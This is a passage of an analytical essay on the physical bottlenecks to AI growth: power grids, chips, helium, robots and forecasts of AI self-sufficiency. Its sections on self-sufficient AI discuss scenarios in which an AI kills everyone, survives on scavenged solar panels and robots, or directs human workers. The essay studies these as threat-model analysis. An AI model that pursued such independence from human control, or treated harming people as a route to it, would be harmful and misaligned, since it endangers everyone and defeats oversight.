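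A similar event in February 2025 also removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand, and one on 22 July 2026 was two and a half times as large. In the 2026 event, a wire pulled free on another 230-kilovolt line, apparently because improperly tightened bolts had let the connection overheat (Wharton, 2026, *Dominion Load Transfer Event*). The switches again worked as designed, and 2,970 megawatts of data centres moved to backup power. With less current flowing, the voltage rose, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect about a minute later. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, less than the sum of the two, because some of the demand overlapped or returned. That is nearly as much as the four gigawatts that data centres served by Dominion, the local utility, used at their peak in 2025 (Blackwell, 2026).

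PJM told power plants to produce less and had the system back within its limits in nine minutes. The data centres returned within half an hour. 404 Media reported flickering power in homes from Washington to Chicago, while PJM found no significant effect on reliability.

Each data centre acted to protect its own computers, but hundreds of backup systems with similar settings responded to the same voltage dip, and their combined response endangered the grid. A shared design flaw can similarly cause servers and their spares to fail together. If the amount of demand that disconnects at once keeps growing, a future event could push the grid's frequency high enough to shut down power plants too.

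The remedy is fairly simple at many sites. Engineers can change the settings so that equipment stays connected through a brief dip. Getting all sites to do this has taken much longer. PJM (2026) proposed requiring it in September, more than two years after the first event. NERC's first mandatory rules for data centres are due by the end of December 2026, but they will not cover how well sites must ride through a dip. NERC expects to add that requirement in 2027.

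### Chips, memory and the machines that make them

AI companies need chips as well as electricity. Colossus 2, xAI's newer site, will have the computing capacity of 1.4 million H100 chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI. The largest sites in mid-2024 had about 100,000. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, produced only one to two million H100s in 2024.

An AI chip needs a processor, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data very quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins them on a single base. A shortage of any one limits the finished product:

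finished chips = smallest of (processors, memory sets, packaging slots)

If factories can make ten million processors, seven million sets of memory and eight million packages, they can complete only seven million AI chips. Doubling the number of processors would not raise that total. More memory would, but only to eight million chips, where packaging becomes the limit.

In 2024 Epoch AI named packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the main constraints on chip production. By 2026 the IEA was reporting a memory shortage that it expected to last until at least the end of 2027. The 3-nanometre lines that make the processors were also full, so no single investment can remove all of these constraints.

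The quickest way to make more processors is to put new machines into an existing factory. Most of the critical machines are for lithography, which prints circuit patterns on silicon, and ASML in the Netherlands makes nearly all of the advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that delivery takes 12 to 18 months and the whole upgrade takes about two years, including installation and defect reduction. A new leading-edge factory takes four to five years from the decision to build. ASML depends on its own suppliers, so a large increase in orders would eventually lengthen the wait for machines.

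Data centres can run on older or different chips, but with less computing power. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own chips because American export controls restrict the leading ones. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates the site's capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's.

### The helium shock of 2026

The war on Iran that began at the end of February 2026 disrupted the supply of helium, which chip factories use to cool silicon wafers, among other things. Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium as a by-product of natural gas, according to Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry*. Iranian missiles hit Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas-export site, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked shipments.

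The price of helium for immediate delivery rose sharply. Even so, about eight weeks into the war, Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026) reported that the credit-rating agency Moody's believed stored helium, long-term contracts and recycled gas were giving chipmakers more time. Chipmakers had to have all of these in place before the war.

Chipmakers could also probably outbid other users for helium, because it is a tiny part of the cost of an AI chip. Epoch AI extended this reasoning to other materials and concluded in April that even a long conflict would probably not affect the growth of AI computing much, unless it escalated dramatically. The memory shortage began before the war, so it is not good evidence against that view. The largest data centres kept growing through September, but this is only weak evidence for the view, because many of their chips were probably made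 before the helium ran short.

Paying more can redirect scarce helium to the buyers who value it most, but it cannot quickly increase the supply, so a longer closure would have forced some users to go without. Electricity for the chip factories could be a harder problem than helium. About a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas passes through the same strait, Taiwan and South Korea import most of their fuel, and a factory cannot store months' worth of electricity.

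### Epoch AI's forecast, two years later

In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether the computing used in the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold each year until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used, would probably be feasible. It considered four limits: power, chips, training data and latency, the unavoidable delay as signals pass through a large model. It expected power to become a constraint first, followed by chips.

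| | Forecast in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of American data-centre capacity | About 15% a year | 22–23% a year in 2025 and 2026 (451 Research, demand on the grid) |
| American AI capacity in 2030 | 30 gigawatts | 50 gigawatts, in a later projection |
| Largest single campus | 1–5 gigawatts by 2030 | 2.3 gigawatts planned for mid-2028 |
| First constraint | Power, then chips | Power, memory and processors all short |

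Horton takes the later projection from Epoch AI. The planned campus is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, and Epoch AI (2026) warns that its power estimates for individual sites can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.4. The quantities in the 2024 forecast have so far been too cautious, if anything, but its order of constraints is less certain. Epoch AI itself argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought, while Horton thinks limits on power could stop the growth in the 2030s without anyone choosing to stop it.

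Horton cites a Bloomberg finding that American developers planned to open 12 gigawatts of data-centre campuses in 2026, but only a third of that was under construction. An insurance specialist quoted by Osmonbekov expects 50–60% of projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedules their developers hope for.

Epoch AI has since argued separately that growth will slow, because as a company buys more computing, it runs into constraints that take longer to remove.

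| Investment in computing | What the company has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

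On average, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. Investors are unlikely to risk a trillion dollars at once, so Epoch AI expects them to fund one stage, wait to see whether it makes money, and then fund the next. Longer lead times make each of those waits longer. OpenAI had over $15 billion of computing in 2025, growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that pace, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expects this around 2035, which implies average growth by a factor of about 1.5 each year.

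As with new mines, a long wait does not have to slow growth if buyers order far enough ahead. Growth slows while the wait is getting longer, or when nobody will commit that far in advance. Whether waits slow growth therefore depends on how cautious investors are, and so far they have not been very cautious. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by 75% in 2026, well before anyone knows what the data centres will earn.

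The predicted slowdown had not appeared by the middle of 2026. Epoch AI found in June that the computing capacity of the largest single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, and in September that its power capacity had doubled every ten months. But builders ordered the equipment for those sites at least a year earlier, so the figures cannot yet reflect today's five-year waits. Funding may also become more limited. Epoch AI calculated in June that investment by five of the largest companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow or use savings to keep expanding at that rate.

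### Which waits could get shorter

Better planning could help most with the connection queue. Gillett criticises the first-come, first-served rule, which leaves valuable projects stuck behind less important ones. Changing the order would help the projects that moved up but delay the rest by as much, while faster studies would help everyone. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM has proposed to examine new power plants and large customers together in a single one-year review. A very capable AI could also quickly calculate how a new site would affect thousands of lines, if the grid companies gave it accurate data.

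Equipment is harder to speed up by thought alone. An AI could design a standard transformer that suits many sites, so manufacturers could build some in advance. Large customers could pay for new factories and promise to buy the output, which would remove most of the risk that made ABB's successors cautious. These steps might shorten the wait considerably after a few years, but a new factory would not deliver transformers within months of starting construction.

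Federal environmental reviews in the United States took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. Epoch AI expects them to be less of an obstacle under the current government, and a developer can start the process before raising the money to build. Because the law sets permit requirements, a legislature could remove most of this delay in a month or double it.

Local opposition to data centres has grown quickly. New York State imposed a moratorium on new data centres in the summer of 2026, and in November voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Arshad reports a survey in which 61% of American adults opposed new data centres in their area. Some of the anger is about money. Researchers at Cornell University found that data centres on four grids paid only $3.1 billion of the $8.3 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused in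 2025. The remaining $5.2 billion is less than 1% of what the largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026, so this complaint looks solvable. But people also worry about noise, pollution and their jobs. A more capable AI might plan a quieter and cleaner site, but it would probably make the worry about jobs worse.

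## Forecasts and disputes about AI running without people

AI depends on people to install transformers, tune chip factories and replace failed servers. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defined a self-sufficient AI population in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as a set of AI systems, with all the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human died.

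| Need | What the machines would have to do alone |
|---|---|
| Power | Run power stations and lines, and build new ones |
| Repair | Maintain and eventually replace their buildings, chips and machines |
| Mining | Dig up very pure quartz and other raw materials, and find substitutes when deposits run out |
| Chip making | Turn quartz into silicon wafers, and wafers into chips |
| Robots | Make and repair the robots that do the physical work |
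| Surprises | Cope with pollution, solar storms and faults they have never met before |

Whether AI meets the definition depends on what companies have installed as well as on what AI can do. If an AI could run a power station through robots, but the electricity company still employed people and owned no robots, the AI would lose electricity soon after the people died.

The jobs in the table also depend on one another. Robots need chips, chip factories need power, and power stations need robots to repair them, so one missing job would eventually stop the rest. Self-sufficiency is therefore harder to achieve than fast growth. By the weak-link formula used earlier for economic growth, an economy could become a hundred times larger if AI took over 99% of the work, but it would still fail without people to do the other 1%.

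### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10–20%. They explain their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation led by Clara Collier for the magazine *Asterisk*.

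Lee's view comes from years of reporting on robots. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels, carried lunch at four miles an hour, and he wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. The robots worked and the company has grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects maintenance and engineering cost too much for a business with thin margins.

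Cotra expects the AI industry to automate much faster than a lunch service. AI companies like new technology, face little consumer regulation, and could take over the slower parts of their supply chain themselves. She therefore doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was good enough. That is plausible for putting robots into an existing factory, but harder to believe for anything that needs a new factory, since a leading-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build and a high-voltage transformer can take just as long to arrive.

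### Hands or brains

Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots are not very useful. Cotra thinks this is mainly because their software isn't good enough, which she believes was the main problem with self-driving cars too. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also far from adequate. Dancing is fairly easy for robots, but picking up a fragile object without crushing it requires exactly the right force. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors for this.

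If a person can do a job by steering a robot remotely, the robot's body is good enough for that job and only the software is missing. In the comments on the essay *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that students have built remote-controlled robots for $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal, even though the robots have no fingers. This is good evidence for Cotra's view when it comes to kitchen work, but much weaker evidence about delicate work, such as replacing a motor in another robot's elbow.

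Collier raised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack the sensors to record what skilled hands feel, so the data needed to train them doesn't exist. Others reply that robots could use different senses, much as self-driving cars make up for poor cameras with lasers and radar. Lee suggested that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs. But mines and power stations keep their equipment for decades, so replacing it all would be slow.

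Cotra wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If so, the main obstacle is cost, which usually falls as production grows. If nobody could build one at any price, Lee's longer forecast would look much more reasonable.

### Robots that break down

Lee contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days. He argues that a robot would not make economic sense if a motor in its elbow wore out every week and it had to go back to the factory.

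Robots that repaired one another could tolerate a lot of breakdowns. The time they have left for other work is

share of time = (U − R) ÷ (U + D)

where U is the number of days a robot works between breakdowns, R is the robot labour each repair takes, and D is how long the broken robot is out of service. If a robot works for seven days and another robot then fixes it in one day, the share is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%. If each repair took six days, it would be 1 ÷ 13, or about 8%. At seven days, the robots would do nothing but repair each other.

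Weekly breakdowns therefore don't rule out self-sufficiency if repairs are quick and the robots can make spare motors. Lee accepts this for a small fleet, saying that an AI that needed only a thousand robots could get by even if they broke down every week. His objection is stronger for the years before self-sufficiency, when somebody has to pay for the robots and could hire people instead. If unreliable robots lose money, companies won't build millions of them, and there will be no fleet to maintain itself.

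### How many robots, and how soon

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots exist. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives one count of 19,100 shipments worldwide and a second count of more than 22,000 from the research firm Counterpoint. A Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. The head of another Chinese industry group put the country's shipments at more than 40,000, but the group did not disclose in its report how it counted them, according to 廖 (2026) in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*.

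By Counterpoint's count, robot shipments almost quadrupled from a year earlier. If factories make 45,000 robots in the first year, roughly Counterpoint's rate, and none wears out, the time needed to build a given number depends on how fast output grows.

| Robots needed | Output doubles every year | Output quadruples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 8 years | 5 years |
| 100 million | 11 years | 6 years |
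| 1 billion | 14 years | 8 years |

Cotra envisions millions of bodies for an AI population of reasonable size. Lee envisions 100 million to a billion robots, and estimates that reaching that number would take 10 to 20 years from the first prototype that can do everything a person can. His estimate is close to the doubling column, so the two disagree more about when a robot worth making in such numbers will exist than about how fast factories can expand. Lee agrees that costs fall predictably once mass production has begun, but he thinks nobody can predict when robots will become reliable enough for it to begin.

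Manufacturers are still trying out humanoids for factory work. 廖 reports that teams of Walker S robots from the Chinese company UBTECH have sorted, assembled and inspected parts on trial production lines. At a Beijing trade show in August 2026, some humanoids danced, while others picked items off conveyor belts and stacked boxes.

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. An almost fourfold increase in shipments in a year is the kind of rise he meant, though it started from a very small base. But Lee also wanted to see repair costs fall, and shipment figures do not show how long the robots last or whether satisfied customers buy more.

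Binder's assumed price of $30,000 per robot seems achievable. AgiBot had revenue of close to $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, or about $31,000 per robot, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). UBTECH's full-size robots and related services brought in 820 million yuan from 1,079 units in 2025, or around $114,000 each at the same exchange rate. The assumption that a $30,000 robot could do a skilled worker's job has far less support.

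### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as the setting that stops one machine from causing a particular fault. Unwritten skill like this is called tacit knowledge. Hanson made a similar point about manufacturing in the debate with Yudkowsky.

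Cotra replies that companies could train AI systems on these jobs before anyone disappeared, because automating them would be profitable. She also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

Lee wasn't sure the profits would be so large. Replacing the workers would save their salaries but might not make a factory run any faster, and he assumed that machines already did most of the routine work. Cotra answered that the real gain would come from building more factories, since AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suggested that the main obstacle might be moving expertise from Taiwan to America. In that case, someone would have to capture the tacit knowledge before robots could help.

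Trial and error also takes time, since some adjustments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. But many faults would show up after a single step of production, so trial and error would probably delay each difficult process by years at most. The delays would add up to decades only if the AI had to solve many such problems one after another. Cotra's replies are convincing for a factory where AI has worked alongside the staff for years, but much less so where it has not.

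Collier asked about the thousands of suppliers further up the chain, where nobody has much reason to train an AI on each particular job. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs, just as general AI systems became able to code, converse and write essays at around the same time. Lee expects companies to stop short of full automation. A specialised robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and lasts longer than a humanoid, so a firm might automate 95–99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. Ordinary commercial incentives could therefore produce enormous growth without ever producing self-sufficient AI.

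### Growing machines instead of building them

Steel and plastic might be the wrong materials for machines that have to run without people. A cut finger heals, and Lee knows of no ordinary manufacturing method that would let a machine heal itself. He compares the problem to flight. Aircraft outperform birds in some ways, but engineers are far from building a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

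Cotra draws a different conclusion from the same facts. She argues that a superintelligent system in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratory research and develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which would make factories full of humanoids unnecessary. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades. Cotra replies that it is hard to be confident the probability is very low.

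Bacteria prove that microscopic machines can copy themselves within hours from common materials, but not that such machines could run an AI system or supply a data centre with parts. Byrnes points out that brains exist, so it must be possible to grow brain-like computers in vats, but a present AI system would still have to move onto that hardware. The biological route would depend on experiments with living cells, some of which have to run at the cells' own pace. This route makes it harder to rule out AI running without people at an early date, but nobody has enough evidence to estimate how likely that is.

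### AI with human hands

A weaker milestone could come much sooner. Cotra describes an AI population that survives with the help of a thousand unskilled people, who wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI tells them. Human bodies already have good hands and heal themselves, so the AI would only have to provide the knowledge. Lee thinks a society in which AI makes the decisions and people do the physical work could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way. Forethought's industrial explosion also starts with AI directing human workers.

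Lee doubts that a thousand people would be nearly enough. Somebody has to climb the telephone poles and crawl under the floors to connect cables. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential metal, someone has to be at that mine. He first suggested tens of millions, though he later said he didn't know the exact number. Even if robots do nearly all the work, the number of separate sites sets a minimum number of people. If the supply chain had 50,000 sites and each needed a crew of 20, the AI would depend on a million people.

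Directing novices is also difficult, as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed. An AI would have to do far better than the models in that trial to enable a novice to work as a chip-factory technician.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them running. She would like someone to map the whole production chain, count the people it needs and track how the number falls.

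### If everyone died tomorrow

AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone in a world like today's would probably doom itself too, because nobody would be left to repair the power stations or run the supply chain for new chips. The group estimates that chips last five to seven years. The AI might believe it could do all the work itself, but it couldn't be confident without having tried. Even robots with perfect hands would not automatically have the skills, just as most people have good hands but can't make a chip.

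One commenter objected that this overlooks obvious ways for an AI to reduce the problem. Some of them come up in the discussion under *Foom & Doom 1*, where Byrnes imagines that everyone dies and leaves one AI, as capable as John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Every chip and panel the robots scavenge lets another copy run, and the robots can build more robots from spare parts.

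A reader answered that the grid would collapse within days. Byrnes had included the solar panel for that reason. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but a resourceful engineer could probably get one working again with car batteries and some wire. The reader had missed that the AI did not depend on the grid, and then agreed that the AI could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

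How far this works depends on how much hardware one AI needs. By NVIDIA's figures, a Rubin chip and its share of the site's equipment draw about 2.5 kilowatts. Supplying that takes some 60 square metres of solar panels, at an average of 40 watts per square metre, plus batteries for the night. Two robots might be able to set that up for one chip. An AI that needed 100,000 chips to run would require about six square kilometres of panels, which the robots could not set up before the power failed.

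How long the chips last matters less than AI Impacts suggests. Byrnes believes they could last for decades if the AI kept them cool and clean. Even if half of them failed every five years, a stock of 100 million would still include about 1.6 million after 30 years. The AI could use that time to build a simpler chip industry. Byrnes suggests machines that draw circuits with electron beams. They can draw finer details than the best lithography machines and are much easier to build, but they are so slow that the AI would need warehouses full of them, covering square kilometres. No company would pay for such a factory today, but an AI without competitors might accept the inefficiency. It is uncertain whether a few robots could build one in 30 years.

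AI Impacts is probably right about a large AI system on today's grid, and Byrnes may be right about a small one on solar power. Cotra's definition sets no deadline for growth to resume, so a very slow recovery might still count as self-sufficiency.

### Waymo and the rare cases

Lee's best example of slow deployment is Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. He says its technology basically works, but Waymo will need years to replace most taxis. In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars, nearly its whole American fleet (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). By the time of its November recalls, the fleet had grown to 4,488 (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). At that pace, the fleet would double about every two years.

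The June recall followed at least 13 cases of cars driving into freeway construction zones. Waymo had already suspended freeway rides in May, and restored them gradually from late July after making changes. Between 1 October and 9 November, 11 more incidents occurred in closed lanes. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around police vehicles holding back traffic. California banned the cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide.

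These failures are rare. At half a million rides a week, 11 incidents in 40 days is about one per 260,000 rides, though only some of those rides used freeways. None of the 11 caused a collision or an injury. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives Waymo's own figures, which show 82% fewer injury crashes than humans over 270 million miles.

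A software fix can reach machines much faster than a factory can replace their worn motors. Waymo, for example, updated its cars to respond better to police hand signals before it filed the recall for that fault. But quick updates don't always work. Federal investigators are examining why the cars kept passing stopped school buses, and most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed a fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). At the end of November, the only remedy for the freeway fault was still to keep the cars off freeways.

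This record supports Lee's warning that the last rare cases can take years. It is less relevant to whether AI could survive alone, because a world without people would have no regulators or school buses, and an occasional wrong turn would be tolerable. Waymo's remote staff matter more, because a self-sufficient fleet would have to manage without them. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that a lot of people work behind the scenes to help the cars when they run into problems.

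### Organisations that change slowly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They see this as a reason to look for faster ways to test drugs, and they criticise people who only point out the bottleneck. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had grouped AI with electricity and the internet as transformative but "normal" technologies.

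Their argument applies most clearly to hospitals, courts and schools. Cotra's forecast concerns a much smaller group of companies with a strong reason to automate, so both could be right. But the AI industry's dependence on electricity companies, mines and transformer makers weakens the forecast, because these suppliers have been slow to expand even with plenty of customers. AI companies could buy some of them, but would still have to deal with public utility commissions and neighbours.

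Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between tasks where a computer can check the answer and open-ended ones. In their early test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. Running a mine or a power grid without people is among the most open-ended kinds of work. If the gap persists, Cotra's estimate of ten years will probably be too short, even if robot bodies improve quickly.

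### What the forecasts are worth

Cotra and Lee are well informed, but they are only two people, and neither derived a date from a model or from a count of the jobs that still need people. Neither runs a mine, a grid or a chip factory. A survey of people who run them would be more useful, although experts can be slow to imagine their own work done differently.

Even short-range forecasts about robots have been poor. Liao (2026), in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's humanoid robot shipments that year from 28,000 to 50,000 when the year was half over. Lee, by contrast, was too optimistic about delivery robots. He has sensibly learned to expect delays, but one disappointing product is weak evidence about an industry with far more money and a much stronger need for automation.

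If self-sufficient AI exists by 2036, that will count heavily against Lee's forecast, which gave it less than a 10% chance even by about 2046. If it doesn't, the evidence will favour Lee's forecast by only about two to one, because Cotra gave her own forecast little more than even odds. The reasons behind the forecasts are easier to check, because within a few years it should be clear whether robots can repair one another, how long they last, and whether a chip factory can run for a month with nobody inside.

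## The arithmetic of a temporary interruption

Until machines can make everything they need, anyone who wants chips or robots depends on others for some of the parts, and a war or shortage can cut off the supply. Most interruptions are temporary, but even a temporary one can leave a country permanently behind, depending on who lost their supply and how each country grows afterwards.

Suppose one country starts building with robots and a second follows two years later. Then parts become unavailable for six months.

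- If both countries lose their supply, neither adds machines, and the ratio between them stays the same. The leader is still better off, because it can use the machines it already has.
- If only the follower loses its supply, the leader gets six more months of growth.
- If a war destroys the follower's factories, the follower also has to replace what it lost. Losing three-quarters of its machines costs it two doublings. If it loses everything, it can't start again until somebody sells it the first few machines.

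A worldwide shortage can become the follower's problem alone if the leader makes its own parts or has stored enough of them.

### Steady growth

If both economies grow at the same continuous rate g, and the follower is L years behind on the same path, then

leader's output ÷ follower's output = e^(gL)

If output doubles every year, as Binder calculates for a fully automated economy, g is 0.693 and a two-year lag gives a ratio of 4. At 3% growth, the same lag gives a ratio of 1.06. The ratio stays constant as long as both keep growing at the same rate.

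A six-month pause for the follower alone raises L to 2.5 years. In the fast economy, the ratio rises by a factor of about 1.4, from 4 to 5.7. In the slow one, it rises from 1.06 to 1.08. At 3% growth, a country would need nearly 12 years to grow by a factor of 1.4.

Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error", given that nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair when predicting the date of an industrial explosion, but the same few years could affect which country comes out ahead, because they could leave one with several times the output of another.

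### Pauses that cost less than their length

The L in the formula measures lost growth, which can be much shorter than the pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. When the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put this delay into its model of AI takeoff, the median result was that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two to three days later. Lifland (2026), who reports this result in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

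The pause sets progress back so little because it stops only pretraining. Researchers can keep looking for better algorithms and improving models that have already been pretrained. When the delayed run starts, it can use whatever they have found. If algorithms improve threefold a year, six weeks of work makes them about 13% more efficient.

What Anthropic loses is six weeks of the new model's help with research. If the new model would make research 6% faster, that costs

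42 days × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days

which is about what the AI Futures Project found. For comparison, suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. A company that stopped everything for six weeks would end up behind by a factor of 1.3, while one that lost 2.5 days would be behind by less than 1.02.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the unused progress that builds up during a pause as an overhang. The paper analyses a proposed limit on how well models may predict text after pretraining. If the limit ended, a company could quickly apply the algorithms it had found in the meantime and return to something close to its original path.

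A rule that delays the use of every new AI model has a larger effect, because each late model also makes its successor late. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model with a 60-day wait before a company could use a new AI model for AI research. In those runs, superintelligence arrived about four months later than with no wait, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Research slows only moderately because it continues with the previous AI model, which is nearly as good.

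Taking away researchers' chips would do much more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting research on AI capabilities to 15% of a company's computing from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Taking the same chips from customers would not cause this delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers, and finds that moving computing from customers to safety doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. So a company that responded to a chip shortage by serving fewer customers could keep its own research on schedule.

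Factories are less able to make up lost time. A chip line that already runs day and night cannot add hours after a six-week stoppage, so its customers permanently lose six weeks of chips.

### Catching up

Followers often grow faster than leaders because they can copy or buy what the leaders already have. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives twentieth-century Japan and China as examples. A simple way to model catch-up uses x, the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower:

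dx/dt = −cx

The solution is x = x₀e^(−ct), where c is the speed of catch-up, so x halves every 0.693 ÷ c years. Because x is the logarithm of the ratio, successive halvings reduce a ratio of 4 to 2, then to 1.4, then to 1.2. Each halving takes three and a half years if c is 0.2 a year, and 35 years if c is 0.02. A pause widens the gap, but the extra gap then shrinks at the same rate as the rest.

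If a lasting handicap, such as an export ban, instead lowers the follower's growth rate by d, the equation becomes dx/dt = d − cx, and x settles at d ÷ c. With d = 0.1 and c = 0.2, the leader stays about 1.65 times as large until the ban ends, and then the gap starts to close.

### Growth that speeds up

An economy that makes its own workers might grow faster as it gets larger. Forethought uses this formula for such growth:

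Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start and k sets the pace. Output would become infinite at time T = 1 ÷ kY₀, so the formula has to fail before then. If two countries start level and one pauses for L years, the ratio between them is

1 + L ÷ (T − t)

The lag stays constant, but it matters more as T approaches. The table gives the ratio between two countries that start at the same level, one of which pauses for the first six months.

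| Type of growth | Just after the pause | After 9 years | After 9.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 3% a year | 1.015 | 1.015 | 1.015 |
| Doubling every year | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Doubling every year, with catch-up at c = 0.2 | 1.41 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Speeding up, with T = 10 years | 1.05 | 1.5 | 6 |

Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* describes an extreme case in which China goes overnight from a six-month lead over the United States to having starships. The essay is sceptical of such scenarios, partly because AI progress often depends on computing power.

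AI research may already be speeding up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress is about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But faster software research doesn't show that factories will multiply at an accelerating rate.

Any real economy would eventually reach a ceiling. Suppose both countries in the last row of the table stop growing at 100 times their original output. The leader reaches that ceiling after 9.9 years, when it is six times as large as the follower. The follower reaches it six months later, and the two are equal again. The leader's advantage is temporary unless it uses those six months to stop the follower from catching up.

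### What would make a gap permanent

| What keeps the gap open | Example | What could close it |
|---|---|---|
| No way to catch up | The leader sells and publishes nothing | A leak, or another seller |
| A minimum scale | An industry is too small to support its own suppliers | Enough outside help to pass the minimum |
| A fixed resource already claimed | The leader owns all the best sites for solar power | A sale, or a successful challenge to the claim |
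| Deliberate exclusion | The leader bans exports of chips | An end to the ban, or smuggling |
| Lost knowledge | The only people who could run a process have died | Rediscovery by trial and error |

If an industry needs a minimum size to sustain itself, a short interruption can start a permanent decline. Suppose an industry can build one new machine a year for every two it has, after replacing worn-out ones, but must divert the equivalent of 100 new machines each year to things it needs at any size, such as a port and a power grid. It grows only if it has more than 200 machines. An industry with 220 would grow. If a missing part closed it for a year and a tenth of its machines were lost to rust, it would restart with 198 and shrink a little faster each year until nothing was left.

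Three machines from abroad at the restart would be enough to save it. So a minimum scale is a trap mainly for followers who can't get help, either because others deliberately exclude them or because nobody else has the machines.

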